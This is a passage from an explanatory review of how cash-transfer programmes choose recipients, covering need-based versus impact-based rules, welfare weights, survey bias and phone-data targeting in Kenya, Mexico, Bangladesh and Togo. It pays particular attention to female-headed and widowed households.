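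A flexible model can fit chance patterns as if they were real differences, so the researchers used cross-fitting. They divided the households into five parts, fitted the model to four and used it to make predictions for the fifth. They did this for each part in turn, so that no household's prediction came from a model fitted to that household's outcome. They repeated the procedure with 150 different divisions.

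The researchers then sorted the households in two ways. The "poorest half" had the lowest predicted consumption per person without a transfer, and the "high-gain half" had the largest predicted gain for the whole household. Within each half, they compared recipients with non-recipients to estimate the actual gains.

One of the five researchers, Paul Niehaus, co-founded GiveDirectly, was its president until 2017 and still sat on its board when the working paper appeared in 2022. In September 2017, before estimating the treatment effects, Haushofer, Miguel and colleagues registered an analysis plan that disclosed his role. Registering the plan first limited their freedom to pick a convenient method later. But they departed from it by choosing the 16 predictors by hand, because the planned selection procedure turned out to be poorly defined.

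### The poorest half and the high-gain half

The table shows the results for annual consumption, in dollars adjusted for Kenyan prices. The transfer was worth about 1,870 of these dollars.

| | All eligible | Poorest half | High-gain half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption per person without a transfer | 729 | about 500 | about 910 |
| Household's gain in consumption | 310 | 247 | 405 |
| Household members | 4.4 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
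| Working-age adults | 1.9 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Female head | 26% | 43% | 20% |
| Widow | 18% | 36% | 12% |

Only 26% of the poorest half of households were also in the half that gained most from aid, whereas about 50% would have been if need and gain were unrelated. The high-gain half gained 64% more than the poorest half, but it would also have consumed almost twice as much per person without aid.

The trade-off was weaker for income. When the researchers sorted households by income instead of consumption, 45% of the poorest half were also in the high-gain half, close to the 50% expected by chance, and the high-gain half gained only about 15 dollars a year more than the poorest half. An agency that wants to raise earnings would therefore face a different choice from one that wants to raise consumption, even with the same households and transfer.

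Household size was by far the most important predictor of both need and gain. Larger households did better without the transfer and gained more from it. Haushofer and colleagues suggest that larger households save money by sharing costs, and that a household with several adults can spare one for a risky but profitable venture. The households that gained most also more often had middle-aged heads, while the poorest households disproportionately had young or old heads.

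The households with the largest gains did not get them by working noticeably longer hours or sending less money to relatives. Those that gained most in consumption also tended to gain most in assets and income, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.79 between the predicted gains. If households differed mainly in how much of the transfer they saved, one would expect those that built up more assets to consume less at first. The researchers found no such pattern and conclude that households probably differed more in the returns they could earn.

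The order reverses when gains are counted per person. Dividing the average gains by average household size gives about 83 dollars in the poorest half and 67 in the high-gain half. The impact-based rule's advantage here therefore comes from reaching more people with each transfer, and the trade-off might be different in a programme that paid per person instead of per household.

The difference in gains is also much less certain than the difference in need. When the researchers used predictors chosen by an algorithm instead of their own, the difference in gains between the high-gain half and the poorest half fell from 158 dollars to 89 (95% confidence interval −65 to 241). When they predicted need using only households in villages without transfers, the difference was 132 dollars (−21 to 285). Both intervals include zero, and neither accounts for uncertainty in how households were sorted.

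The choice of statistical method matters even more. An ordinary regression predicted that the half with the largest predicted gains would gain 821 dollars. They actually gained 351 dollars, hardly more than the 335 gained by the poorest half. With LASSO, a regression that penalises complexity, the half with the largest predicted gains gained 314 dollars, slightly less than the 322 gained by the poorest half.

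Haushofer and colleagues argue that these regressions are unsuited to estimating gains from aid because they subtract predicted consumption without a transfer from predicted consumption with one. If one type of household happens to have a bad year in the villages without transfers, that type will look both poorer and more responsive to aid than it is. The causal forest avoids much of this problem by estimating gains directly. Still, the trade-off in gains appears clearly with only one of the three methods, so it needs confirmation in another trial.

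Recipients' spending also complicates estimates of who gains most. An earlier analysis of the trial estimated that each dollar transferred raised local economic activity by about 2.50 dollars. Every eligible household in a chosen village received money, so a shopkeeper's measured gain includes the effects of both her own transfer and her neighbours' purchases. Giving the next transfer to shopkeepers would increase only the first effect. Among households that received nothing, the researchers found no reliable predictable differences in such indirect gains. They also argue that recipients who gain more will probably spend more locally, which would strengthen the case for serving them.

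### How much a planner must favour the poor

A combined rule ranks households by the increase in welfare that a transfer brings, here adjusted for household size:

$$n_h\left[W\!\left(\hat{y}_h^0 + \frac{\hat{\Delta}_h}{n_h}\right) - W\!\left(\hat{y}_h^0\right)\right]$$

Here $n_h$ is the number of people in household $h$, $\hat{y}_h^0$ is predicted consumption per person without a transfer, and $\hat{\Delta}_h$ is the household's predicted gain. The next table shows which households the rule selects when $W$ is Atkinson's function and the budget covers half of all households. Some predicted consumption values were negative, so the researchers first shifted the whole distribution to make the lowest value 200 dollars.

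| Inequality aversion $\eta$ | Share of the poorest half served | Share of the high-gain half served |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 87% |
| 1 | 43% | 78% |
| 2 | 53% | 68% |
| 4 | 64% | 59% |

The rule serves more of the poorest half than of the high-gain half only when inequality aversion is somewhere above 2. Even at 4, it leaves out more than a third of the poorest half.

The main analysis uses another function, $W(y) = (1 - e^{-\alpha y})/\alpha$, so the welfare weight $e^{-\alpha y}$ falls by the same proportion with each extra dollar of consumption. At $\alpha = 0.001$, the combined rule serves 54% of the poorest half and 68% of the high-gain half. These shares are 91% and 35% at $\alpha = 0.0075$, and 96% and 29% at $\alpha = 0.015$. Haushofer and colleagues conclude in the published June 2025 article that serving only the poorest is unattractive unless the planner's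 preferences are "extremely redistributive".

These preferences can strongly favour poorer people. If one person consumes 500 dollars a year and another consumes 910, an extra dollar for the poorer person counts about 1.5 times as much as one for the richer person at $\alpha = 0.001$, more than 20 times as much at 0.0075, and more than 400 times as much at 0.015. The researchers illustrate the same settings with a gamble that pays either nothing or 100 dollars with equal chances. A person with $\alpha = 0.0075$ would value this gamble at 41 dollars, which suggests only mild caution. The effect is smaller here because the stakes of the gamble are much smaller than the gap between the two people's yearly consumption.

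The central value of $\alpha$, 0.001, comes from laboratory estimates of attitudes to risk among people in Nairobi. The rationale is that people who did not know whether they would be rich or poor might choose rules for society as they choose between gambles. Someone who rejects that analogy has no reason to base the planner's inequality aversion on these estimates, and the researchers accept that a planner may favour the poor more strongly. Their result shows what follows from each value of $\alpha$, but the trial cannot establish which value is right.

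Earlier versions of the figures can mislead. With consumption as the outcome, the combined rule at $\alpha = 0.015$ gave 64% of its transfers to households outside the poorest half in the 2022 working paper, but 4% in the published article. The article also misprinted a value in one row for assets as 0.010, which the American Economic Review's *Erratum* (2025) corrected to 0.0010.

### Widows and female heads under each rule

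Widow-headed households and those with few or no working-age adults seemed to gain less, so Haushofer and colleagues warned in the 2022 version that serving the households with the largest gains may deepen existing inequalities, since the method might direct aid to groups that already have social advantages. They suggested that marginalised households may need larger or longer support to benefit fully, which cannot be determined by following households for about two years after a single transfer. They did not conclude that households with smaller gains should go without aid.

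To check how far the warning applies, the next table gives the approximate share of female-headed households that each rule would serve. The shares are calculated from published data on the make-up of the groups. Each rule serves half of all eligible households, and the combined rule uses the central setting of inequality aversion.

| Outcome used for the ranking | Need-based | Combined | Impact-based |
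|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 83% | 75% | 38% |
| Assets | 73% | 70% | 38% |
| Income | 87% | 59% | 42% |

With consumption as the outcome, the impact-based rule serves 38% of female-headed households and 54% of male-headed ones. The choice of rule matters even more for widows. The need-based rule serves about 97% of them and the impact-based rule about 32%.

The combined rule selects 75% of female-headed households and 42% of male-headed ones, even though at this setting it selects more of the high-gain half than of the poorest half. The warning therefore applies mainly to rules that give need little or no weight. The combined rule selects female-headed households more often because many of them are both poor and likely to gain something, while many of the households it drops are large and relatively well off.

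These figures describe who falls into each group. They do not show that having a female head reduces the gain from a transfer. Widows often live in small households with few adults, and household size influences the predictions most.

In their earlier analysis of the trial, Egger and colleagues found no significant difference in gains between female and male respondents. The $p$-values, which give the probability of a difference at least as large arising by chance if none existed, were 0.34 for consumption, 0.61 for assets and 0.66 for income. Gains also did not differ significantly between married and unmarried respondents. But many of the female and male respondents lived in the same kind of household, so the comparison by sex provides little evidence about households headed by women.

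Haushofer and colleagues also call these tests only moderately powered, meaning they could easily miss a real difference. The sample contains about 1,200 female-headed households. Judging by the width of the published intervals, the estimated gap between female- and male-headed households would have to exceed roughly 200 dollars to be statistically significant. That is about two thirds of the average gain, so the tests could miss a difference large enough to matter.

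A rule that passes over a poor household once is likely to do so again. The researchers simulated a second round of transfers, applying the combined rule again after the first round had changed people's circumstances. At the central setting, 88% of the poorest households that had received a transfer in the first round received another in the second, compared with 11% of the poorest households that had missed out. The rule would therefore keep helping some poor households and leave out others for years, unless the agency limited repeat transfers or set places aside.

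A planner could also give widows extra weight for reasons other than low consumption. The researchers had no data on Kenyans' views on this, so they used a 2012 study in which Alatas and colleagues asked Indonesian villagers to rank their neighbours for a small cash transfer. Among households of the same size and consumption per person, the rankings implied that villagers valued a gain to a widow-headed household 47% to 60% more than the same gain to another household. Having children raised a household's weight by 17% to 29%.

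Applying these weights in Kenya would raise the share of the poorest half served from 26% to 44% when the planner has no other preference for the poor, and from 54% to 59% at the central setting. The calculation assumes that every Indonesian household gained the same amount. If widows there gained less than others, the villagers must have given them even more weight to rank them so highly. Inferring values from a ranking therefore requires estimates of how much each kind of household gains.

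### The values implied by PROGRESA's ranking

*(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2022) develops a method that uses such estimates and applies it to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997 and paid poor families cash on conditions such as school attendance. The government introduced the programme in stages across 506 villages, which created a randomised comparison. PROGRESA ranked households by a poverty score, which gave indigenous households higher priority on average. The ranking alone cannot show whether the programme favoured indigenous households because of their ethnicity or whether they gained more from the aid.

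Suppose an indigenous family would gain 60 from a transfer and another family would gain 40. If the programme gives them equal priority, it treats a gain of 60 to the indigenous family as worth the same as a gain of 40 to the other, so the indigenous family's welfare weight is two thirds of the other's. The indigenous family could have a lower weight even if the programme puts it first. If its weight were 0.8 times the other family's, its gain would count as 48, which is still more than 40.

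The method extends this reasoning to thousands of households and several outcomes. A causal forest first estimates how the programme changes consumption, children's health and school attendance for each kind of household. The value of serving household $i$ is then

$$\Delta S_i = \mu(x_i)\left(\Delta v_{i0} + \sum_{j>0}\lambda_j\,\Delta v_{ij} + C\right)$$

Here $\mu(x_i)$ is the welfare weight of a household with characteristics $x_i$, $\Delta v_{i0}$ is its gain in consumption, $\Delta v_{ij}$ is its gain in outcome $j$, such as health, and $\lambda_j$ is the value of that outcome relative to consumption. The constant $C$ allows the transfer to have some value even if it changes none of these outcomes. The researchers look for the weights that make the programme's actual ranking most likely, treating departures from the formula as random error.

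In the 2022 version, the ranking was consistent with weighting indigenous households 11.7% lower than others. At that weight, ignoring $C$, an indigenous household would rank above an otherwise similar one only if it gained at least 13% more. Indigenous households gained much more than others, so they often ranked first anyway. The ranking also implied a weight 5.7% higher for each additional household member and 32.8% lower if the household head had a high school education.

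The final version appeared in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 with somewhat different numbers. In *The hidden values in government policy decisions*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) write that PROGRESA ranked indigenous households about 60% higher in its poverty score, but they give a value of −0.17 for the weight on being indigenous. If this is the logarithm of the weight, as the form of the earlier model suggests, indigenous households received about 16% less weight than others. The researchers cautiously report no sign that the programme favoured indigenous households and some evidence that it slightly disfavoured them.

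Whether this is unfair depends on how fairness is measured. Indigenous households had a better chance of a transfer than others and gained more from it, so neither action fairness nor a comparison of average gains would show them at a disadvantage. But a planner who valued everyone's gains equally would have ranked them even higher. Because a poverty score ignores gains, it implicitly gives less weight to households that gain more than others with the same score.

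The implied weights describe a ranking, not its designers' motives. In 1997, nobody could have known the treatment effects that the researchers later estimated from the trial. Björkegren and colleagues also warn that any outcome they leave out of the formula counts as worthless. If a biased official ranked people by race but the analyst left race out of the characteristics, the bias could appear as a preference about income.

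The weights also depend on how analysts measure consumption. The audit in Björkegren and colleagues' summary uses the logarithm of consumption per person, so a given sum counts for more in a poor family. If it used pesos instead, the gains of indigenous households might exceed those of others by a smaller margin, which would raise the implied weight on indigenous households.

The method can also work in reverse, deriving a ranking of households from stated values. In the 2022 version, a planner who cared only about schooling would have served richer households first, while one who cared only about health would have served indigenous households first. The choice of outcome can therefore determine which ethnic group receives priority, even if the planner has no view on ethnicity.

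The researchers surveyed residents of Mexico in 2023 to find out which values they held. Most preferred priorities similar to PROGRESA's, but they favoured indigenous households, which the programme did not. An agency with such results could raise the weight on indigenous households and recalculate the ranking. It would still have to decide whose opinions count, since the researchers surveyed residents in general about a programme meant for the poor.

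### Trials that found little or no trade-off

Targeting aid by need can conflict with targeting it by impact only if some households gain more than others. Rehill and Biddle (2024), in *Causal machine learning in public policy evaluation*, found little variation in the effects of Tayssir, a Moroccan programme. Tayssir began in 2008 and randomly assigned areas to different kinds of payment for families with schoolchildren. It presented one kind, a labelled transfer, as help with education and paid it without checking attendance. It paid the others only if children attended school, as recorded by teachers, inspectors or fingerprint readers.

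Rehill and Biddle examined whether any of 1,936 characteristics recorded before the programme predicted how the conditions affected mathematics test scores. Average scores were slightly lower under all three kinds of condition than under the labelled transfer, but none of the differences was statistically significant. No group responded differently enough to justify imposing conditions on it alone. Spending on footwear was among the more important predictors, but the researchers had no theoretical explanation for this.

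This evidence bears only indirectly on who should receive aid, because Rehill and Biddle compared two ways of paying a transfer and excluded families that received none. Households that respond alike to a condition might still differ greatly in how much they gain from the cash. Test scores are also only one outcome, and a search through so many variables can miss moderate differences.

Rehill and Biddle describe a Kenyan programme for orphans and vulnerable children in which attaching conditions to payments made little difference to most families but harmed the poorest, who found the conditions hardest to meet. For example, a family that depends on a child's labour may lose the payment because it cannot spare the child for school.

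A trial in Niger comes closer to testing the trade-off. Premand and Schnitzer (2021) compared the effects of a cash programme across villages that chose recipients by different methods, including a proxy means test. According to Haushofer and colleagues, Premand and Schnitzer found no evidence that choosing the poorest reduced the programme's impact. But the trial compared methods that agencies already use. A rule designed to find the households with the largest gains might have done better than any of them, or households' gains might not have differed in ways that such a rule could use.

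In Malawi, Basurto and colleagues found that village chiefs tended to give subsidised farm inputs to households that could use them more productively than the households a proxy means test would have chosen. The chiefs were supposed to help the needy, but they moved some way towards allocating by impact, without using a statistical model. Farm inputs need land and labour to be useful, so their benefits probably vary more between households than those of cash for food.

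None of these trials shows how gains are divided within households, because they compare households or, in Morocco, pupils. According to course slides from the International Growth Centre (2025), a research organisation that works with governments, programmes pay women so often that there is little evidence on what difference this makes. Some existing comparisons of paying women and paying men were too small to detect meaningful differences.

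## Which poor households are missed: evidence from surveys and phone records

Most programmes rank households by need, and researchers can find out which poor households a need-based rule misses without running a trial. They take a survey that measured consumption, calculate the score each household would have received, and count the poor households that would not have received benefits. They can repeat the count for widows, female-headed households or any other group the survey identifies.

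A sound audit tests the formula on households whose data were not used to build it, but programmes often skip this step. Dietrich, Malerba and Gassmann reviewed the public documents of cash transfer programmes in East Africa in 2021 and found none that had designed its formula to predict outside the original sample.

Even a careful audit can miss errors, because the same survey usually supplies both the outcome that the formula predicts and the standard for judging the predictions. If interviewers record too little of what one group consumes, the formula will rank that group as poorer than it is, and the audit will count the resulting mistakes as correct. A larger sample does not correct this bias. The audit also can't detect women who are poor within better-off households, or people the survey never reached. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*, the study of transfers in 34 countries,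 warns that household surveys probably under-represent refugees, displaced people and stateless people.

### Why survey errors count against small households

*Predicting social assistance beneficiaries* (Dietrich, Malerba and Gassmann, 2024) uses data from an experiment in Tanzania in 2007 and 2008. Researchers randomly assigned about 4,000 households to eight different consumption questionnaires. Some households recalled what they had consumed, while others kept a diary for two weeks. Because the assignment was random, any systematic difference between the answers came from the method.

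Consumption diaries are generally more accurate than recall questions because people forget things. Based on recall, 44% of households were below the poverty line, compared with 37% based on diaries. The difference was only 3 percentage points in households of up to five people, but 8 or 12 points in larger ones (the paper gives both figures), probably because the person who answers for a large household does not know everything the others consume.

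A formula trained on recall answers therefore overstates how strongly household size predicts poverty. Suppose a household of three and a household of eight both consume 1.20 dollars per person a day, but recall answers record 1.15 dollars for the first and 0.95 for the second. The formula will rank households of eight as poorer than households of three, and the small households will lose priority for benefits because the large households' consumption was under-recorded.

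Dietrich and colleagues measured the harm from errors by giving more weight to missing a very poor household than to missing one just below the poverty line. They used the welfare weights of the Atkinson function, set to 1 for a household at the line. They then simulated dividing a fixed budget equally among all households that the formula classified as poor, and compared the result with a perfect allocation that gives each truly poor household one unit.

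The next table compares a formula trained on diaries with one trained on recall answers, using counts from the working paper version of Dietrich, Malerba and Gassmann (2023). Both formulas classified the same 300 households, of which 118 were poor according to their diaries.

| | Trained on diaries | Trained on recall |
|---|---|---|
| Poor households served | 75 | 93 |
| Poor households missed | 43 | 25 |
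| Other households served | 42 | 66 |
| Exclusion error rate | 36% | 21% |
| Inclusion error rate | 36% | 42% |
| Units per recipient | 1.01 | 0.74 |

The recall formula misses fewer poor households than the diary formula, but it classifies 159 households as poor instead of 117, so each recipient gets less. Poor households as a whole receive about 69 units under the recall formula and 76 under the diary formula.

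The weighted loss was up to 5 percentage points higher with the recall formula, and this difference made up nearly 30% of the total loss from errors. When Dietrich and colleagues used only the most closely supervised diaries, that share rose to almost half, though the test had only 105 households. The difference was about 8 points for smaller households and less than 3 for larger ones. Part of the loss arises because the recall formula divides the money among more households. A programme that pays a fixed amount to a fixed number of the lowest scorers should avoid that part, but it would still rank small households too low.

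The method of comparing households of different sizes matters even more. Consumption per person ignores the savings from sharing housing or a kitchen. When Dietrich and colleagues divided consumption by the square root of household size instead, recall bias accounted for 80% of the loss among smaller households.

The timing of a survey also affects which households are classified as poor. In a survey of 11,280 households in Malawi, with interviews running through 2004 and 2005, poverty was 61% in the harvest season and 69% in the lean season, and the seasonal change was larger for smaller households. Of 1,125 households interviewed in the harvest season, 60% were poor, but a formula trained on harvest data classified 64% as poor and one trained on lean-season data classified 76%. The two formulas classified 16% of smaller households differently but only 5% of larger ones, partly because one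 person joining or leaving changes a small household's score more.

Consumption in Malawi really does differ between seasons, so the Malawian result is not label bias in the same sense. But the month of the survey can determine which households a programme serves years later. At an inequality aversion of 0.7, training on the wrong season accounted for about half of the weighted loss, and smaller households bore more than two thirds of this extra loss.

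Rules with similar accuracy can also differ in the losses they cause. In Malawi, a machine learning model classified 81% of households correctly and a simple regression 80%, but the machine learning model had a higher weighted loss, mainly because of the size of the transfers. Published error rates can also mislead if readers overlook which households they are measured against. Dietrich and colleagues report exclusion errors of 7% in Malawi and 11% in Tanzania as shares of all households. As shares of poor households, the measure used in the rest of this account, the errors are 11% and 25%.

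Dietrich and colleagues did not compare male-headed and female-headed households. But their result matters for women wherever female-headed households are smaller than others, as they probably were in the Kenyan trial.

### Female-headed households in Bangladesh

The most direct measurement for female-headed households comes from Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*. They worked with a cash transfer programme in Cox's Bazar, in southern Bangladesh. The programme paid about 300 dollars to each of 22,000 households and aimed to reach the poorest 21%. They interviewed 5,006 households about their consumption and compared several ways of choosing recipients.

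The proxy means test used 45 characteristics, including household size and the sex of the head. For the phone method, the researchers obtained records from all four mobile operators for households that consented. They turned these records into 1,578 measures, such as how often a person topped up credit or used mobile data, and a model predicted consumption from them. In the community method, meetings of 12 to 25 residents picked the poorest fifth of their neighbourhood. The researchers trained the models on three quarters of the households and tested them on the rest, repeating this with 100 random splits.

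The proxy means test found 52% of the poorest households, the phone method 32% and the community meetings 26%. Random selection would have found 21%. A scorecard of ten simple questions found 42%, so a short interview found more of these households than the phone records did.

The next table shows how much each characteristic changed a household's chance of selection, in percentage points, holding consumption and the other recorded characteristics constant. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

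| | Proxy means test | Phone records | Community meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female head | +7 (−1 to +14) | +1 (−7 to +9) | +4 (−4 to +12) |
| Widowed head | −3 (−13 to +7) | −3 (−14 to +8) | +12 (+1 to +23) |
| Larger household, by one standard deviation | +16 (+13 to +18) | 0 (−3 to +2) | −2 (−5 to 0) |

No method clearly disadvantages female household heads as such, and the proxy means test may favour them. But the comparison used only 1,252 households, so it cannot rule out a disadvantage of 7 points under the phone method.

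Household size matters far more under the proxy means test. Of two households with the same consumption per person, the smaller one is much less likely to receive a transfer. A widow living with one child could therefore lose more from the size of her household than she gains from being a female head. The direction matches the Tanzanian result, but the cause may differ. The formula relies heavily on household size because large households are poorer on average, so it wrongly excludes some poor small households even if the survey recorded everyone's consumption correctly.

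The community meetings chose widows and widowers more often than their consumption would justify. Aiken and colleagues suggest that neighbours may know about hardships that a survey misses, or may think that widowed people deserve help for reasons other than low consumption. The meetings had to identify the households with the lowest socio-economic status, which is not the same as the lowest consumption. If the second explanation is right, some of the "errors" in the 26% figure are disagreements about whom the programme is for. The Indonesian villagers whose rankings gave extra weight to widows seem to have held a similar view of who deserves help.

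GiveDirectly, which ran the programme, writes that phone-based selection "matched survey-based methods". That is hard to reconcile with its accuracy of 32%, when survey-based methods reached 52%, or 42% with the short scorecard. A stronger argument for phone data is its low cost. Suppose a programme has a million dollars to screen 100,000 households and give grants of 100 dollars. If interviews cost 4 dollars each, it can afford 6,000 grants, and at an accuracy of 52% it reaches 3,120 poor households. If phone screening costs almost nothing, it can afford 10,000 grants and reaches 3,200 poor households at an accuracy of 32%. These costs are invented, but Aiken and colleagues estimate from real budgets that phone-based selection would produce the most welfare in up to 30% of countries' social assistance programmes.

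### Phone records in Togo

Togo's government had already used phone data to choose recipients during the pandemic. In April 2020 it launched Novissi, an emergency programme that paid people through their mobile phones. The government had no register of poor households, and its last census, from 2011, did not record wealth. To extend the programme to rural areas, it worked with GiveDirectly and a research team. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) reports the team's results.

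The programme first used wealth estimates from satellite images to identify the 100 poorest of the country's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative units. Within these cantons, a model then predicted each phone subscriber's living standard from records of calls, texts, mobile data and mobile money. The researchers trained the model on a telephone survey of 8,915 subscribers. The programme could pay 29% of those who registered, so the audit measured how many of the poorest 29% each method would identify.

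| Method | Rural programme | Simulated national programme |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records with machine learning | 47% | 50% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 33% | 48% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 39% | 45% |
| Poorest occupation first | 41% | 52% |
| Proxy means test | not available | 63% |
| Random selection | 30% | 29% |

In the rural programme, selection by phone records identified 47% of the poor, compared with 33% for selection by canton. In the national simulation, the advantage over selection by canton shrank to 2 percentage points, and a simple rule that put farm workers first did slightly better than the phone model. Aiken and colleagues conclude that phone data help most where people live in similar circumstances, because it is hard to identify the poorest there by place and occupation.

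The rural figures also show a limit of the audit. A telephone interview was too short to measure consumption, so the researchers defined "poor" by a proxy means test, which explained only 48% of the variation in consumption nationally. A version built for rural areas explained 17% of the variation there. The national test also included a household's prefecture as an input, which gave selection by prefecture an advantage in the comparison. The 47% is therefore the share of people with low proxy means test scores whom the phone model found. The national simulation does not have this weakness because it used measured consumption.

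Accuracy also depends on recent data. When the model and phone records were about two years old, the share of recipients who were poor fell by 10% to 14%, nearly as much as the phone method had raised it compared with selection by area.

Aiken and colleagues tested whether these methods treated groups differently, comparing households by the head's sex, ethnicity, religion, age, disability, number of children and marital status. They first measured how far each group's predicted rank differed from its true rank. By this measure, the phone model was not systematically more likely to wrongly exclude women than men. It also produced no significant exclusion errors for particular ethnic groups, religions, age groups or types of household, although accuracy differed slightly between groups.

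The second measure compared the share of each group selected with the share that was poor. No method achieved perfect parity, and selection by area produced the largest differences. This is a weak test of exclusion, however, as the formula shows:

$$\frac{TP + FP}{N} - \frac{TP + FN}{N} = \frac{FP - FN}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of households in the group, $TP$ is the number of poor households that receive the benefit, $FP$ is the number of other households that receive it, and $FN$ is the number of poor households that do not. The result is zero whenever the programme wrongly includes as many households as it wrongly excludes. Suppose 30 of 100 female-headed households are poor, and a programme selects 30 of the 100, but only 10 of those selected are poor. The programme wrongly includes 20 households and wrongly excludes 20, so the group passes the test even though two thirds of its poor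 households receive nothing.

The fairness tests also excluded the households most likely to miss out on benefits. They used the national survey of 2018 and 2019, in which only 4,171 of 6,171 households provided a phone number that matched the operators' records. Average consumption was 1.75 dollars per person a day in households that gave no number and 2.56 dollars in those that gave one. The survey did not record whose number it was, so a female-headed household's score might have been based on a son's calls. The tests therefore show that the model was reasonably fair among households with an active phone, but they do not establish that it was fair to female-headed households in general.

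### Women without a phone record

In the same Togolese survey, 79% of men owned a phone but only 53% of women did. In rural areas, the figures were 71% and 33%. About 15% of people lived in households with no phone. Ownership was probably higher by late 2020, because phones were spreading, but the gap between rural men and women was too large to close in two years.

Phone ownership affects both who can receive the money and whose data is used to train the model. Women made up only 23% of respondents to the telephone survey used to train the rural model. This left far less data on how poor women use phones, so the model may be less accurate for women than for men.

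Several people could register through one phone if each had their own SIM card, so a woman could borrow a relative's phone to apply. But the model could score only SIM cards with at least one outgoing call or text between March and September 2020, so a woman who got her first SIM card to apply would have had no score. About 27% of registrations came from cards with no such record. Aiken and colleagues think that many of these people had bought a new card to apply or had used one that was normally idle.

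Needing a phone was only one of several obstacles. Applicants also needed a voter card, had to hear about the programme, and had to answer questions on a basic phone menu that required some reading. About 35% of the voters estimated to be poor tried to register. Of all who tried, poor or not, 72% succeeded, after an average of four attempts. The model selected 61% of the poor people in the telephone survey who had a voter card and managed to register. If these rates are roughly independent, the programme selected about 15% of poor adults in the eligible cantons. A perfect model would have raised that only to about 25%, because most of the poor people who were missed never registered. A fairness test of the model would not include them.

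Households without phones are not always the poorest. In the Bangladeshi study, only 4% of households had no phone, and they consumed slightly more on average than those with phones (6.49 dollars per person a day, compared with 6.15). The researchers still ranked them last under the phone method, because they had no phone records for the model to score. Among households with the same consumption, owning a phone raised the chance of selection by 32 percentage points.

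Other records have the same problem. Pritadrajati notes that someone who sells food from home or works unpaid in a family business may leave almost no records. A programme that relies on digital records therefore needs another way for people without them to apply, such as an interview at home.

### What it costs to equalise error rates

If an audit shows that a rule misses a larger share of poor households in one group than in another, the programme can set a different cutoff for each group. The drawbacks depend on why the rates differ. Suppose a district has 200 poor male-headed households, 100 poor female-headed households and money for 300 benefits. With a common cutoff, the programme identifies 140 of the poor male-headed households and 50 of the poor female-headed ones, so it misses 30% and 50% respectively.

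In one version of this invented district, the scores are unbiased but less precise for women. Moving 40 benefits from male-headed to female-headed households equalises the rates at 38%. The female-headed households added have higher scores, and only 30% of them are poor, compared with 40% of the male-headed households they replace. The programme finds 12 more poor female-headed households and 16 fewer poor male-headed ones, so the total falls from 190 to 186.

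In the other version, the formula overstates the living standards of female-headed households, as it would if they were small and the survey had recall bias, so many of those just above the cutoff are poor. If 60% of them are poor, compared with 40% of the male-headed households turned away, moving 25 benefits from male-headed to female-headed households equalises the rates at 35%. The programme then finds 195 poor households, five more than before, so correcting the bias improves both fairness and accuracy.

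An agency can't use the survey that caused the bias to tell the two versions apart. In the second version, that survey would record many of the poor female-headed households as not poor, so the audit would show a smaller gap between the groups and a higher cost of closing it. The agency needs a better measurement, such as the supervised diaries in Tanzania, for at least a small sample.

Equal error rates also conflict with other reasonable standards, such as using the same cutoff for everyone or serving each group in proportion to its size. The Togo team cites *Algorithmic targeting of social policies*, a 2020 study by Noriega-Campero and colleagues, on how these conflicts affect the running of social programmes. Disagreements over which standard to use, which groups to prioritise and whether to favour disadvantaged groups lead to complicated compromises.

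### How the poverty target decides who is missed

So far, "missing" a household has meant giving nothing to one below the poverty line. But governments usually want to reduce poverty, and who should come first depends on how they measure it. The poverty rate is the share of people below the line. The poverty gap is the average amount by which people fall short of the line, counting those above it as zero.

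With perfect information, the cheapest way to reduce the poverty rate is to help the people just below the poverty line. If the line is 100, a budget of 15 can lift one household from 95 and another from 90, but a household at 40 would still be poor after receiving all of it. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* proves that this tendency to favor households near the line can persist when the planner has only imperfect predictions.

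The reason lies in what one more dollar achieves. Let $c$ be the poverty line, $Y$ a household's consumption and $t(x)$ the transfer to households with characteristics $x$. For a small increase in the transfer, the reductions per dollar are

$$\text{poverty rate: } f\big(c - t(x) \mid x\big) \qquad\qquad \text{poverty gap: } P\big(Y + t(x) < c \mid x\big)$$

The first expression is the density of such households that are right at the line after the transfer. The second is the probability that such a household is still poor. (The study divides the gap by $c$, which does not change the ranking.)

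Suppose the poverty line is $100. Households of one type consume between $80 and $110, spread evenly, and households of another type consume between $30 and $60. An extra dollar for every household lifts about 3% of the first type over the line and none of the second, so a programme that wants to cut the poverty rate with a small budget starts with the first type. A programme that wants to minimise the poverty gap, the total amount by which poor households fall short of the line, starts with the second type, because all of those households are poor, compared with two thirds of the first type. If widows with small children mostly belong to the second type, the programme that targets the poverty rate leaves most of them out, even when every prediction is accurate.

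Minimising the poverty gap is fairer than minimising the poverty rate, and it need not cost more. Using surveys from 34 countries, the study estimated the cost of reducing extreme poverty to 1% in each country. Rules that minimised the gap cost no more than rules that minimised the rate, even when the aim was to lower the rate. This is probably because minimising the rate requires the planner to estimate how many households of each type are exactly at the poverty line, which is harder than estimating what share of them fall below a given level.

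The poverty rate is a particularly poor measure of a programme's effect when transfers are small. Payments of about a fifth of what poor people consume are common in real programmes, and in the simulations they lifted few households over the poverty line, whatever the budget. A government that judges such a programme by the poverty rate will count only the benefits to recipients who were already close to the line.

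If transfers can vary in size and the planner knows how consumption is distributed, minimising the gap also minimises the highest poverty rate that remains in any group of households with the same characteristics. But this protects only groups that the characteristics identify. The study left out ethnicity, tribe, religion and caste because their use would be controversial, so a poor minority that resembles its neighbours in every other recorded respect could still have a higher poverty rate after the transfers.

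Finally, the number of poor people reached depends on how a programme handles uncertain predictions. Yamin shows that treating each prediction as exact concentrates money on the households with the largest predicted poverty gaps, some of which look so poor only because of noise. His alternative shrinks each estimate towards values typical of the population, more strongly when the estimate is less precise. In simulations for nine African countries, it reached about 1.8 times as many poor people with the same budget and achieved the same reduction in the poverty gap with 6.7% less money. But like other forms of shrinkage, it can disadvantage a small group. If the survey includes few female-headed households, those that appear poorest could receive less than male-headed households with the same prediction.

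## Systems in operation and the courts

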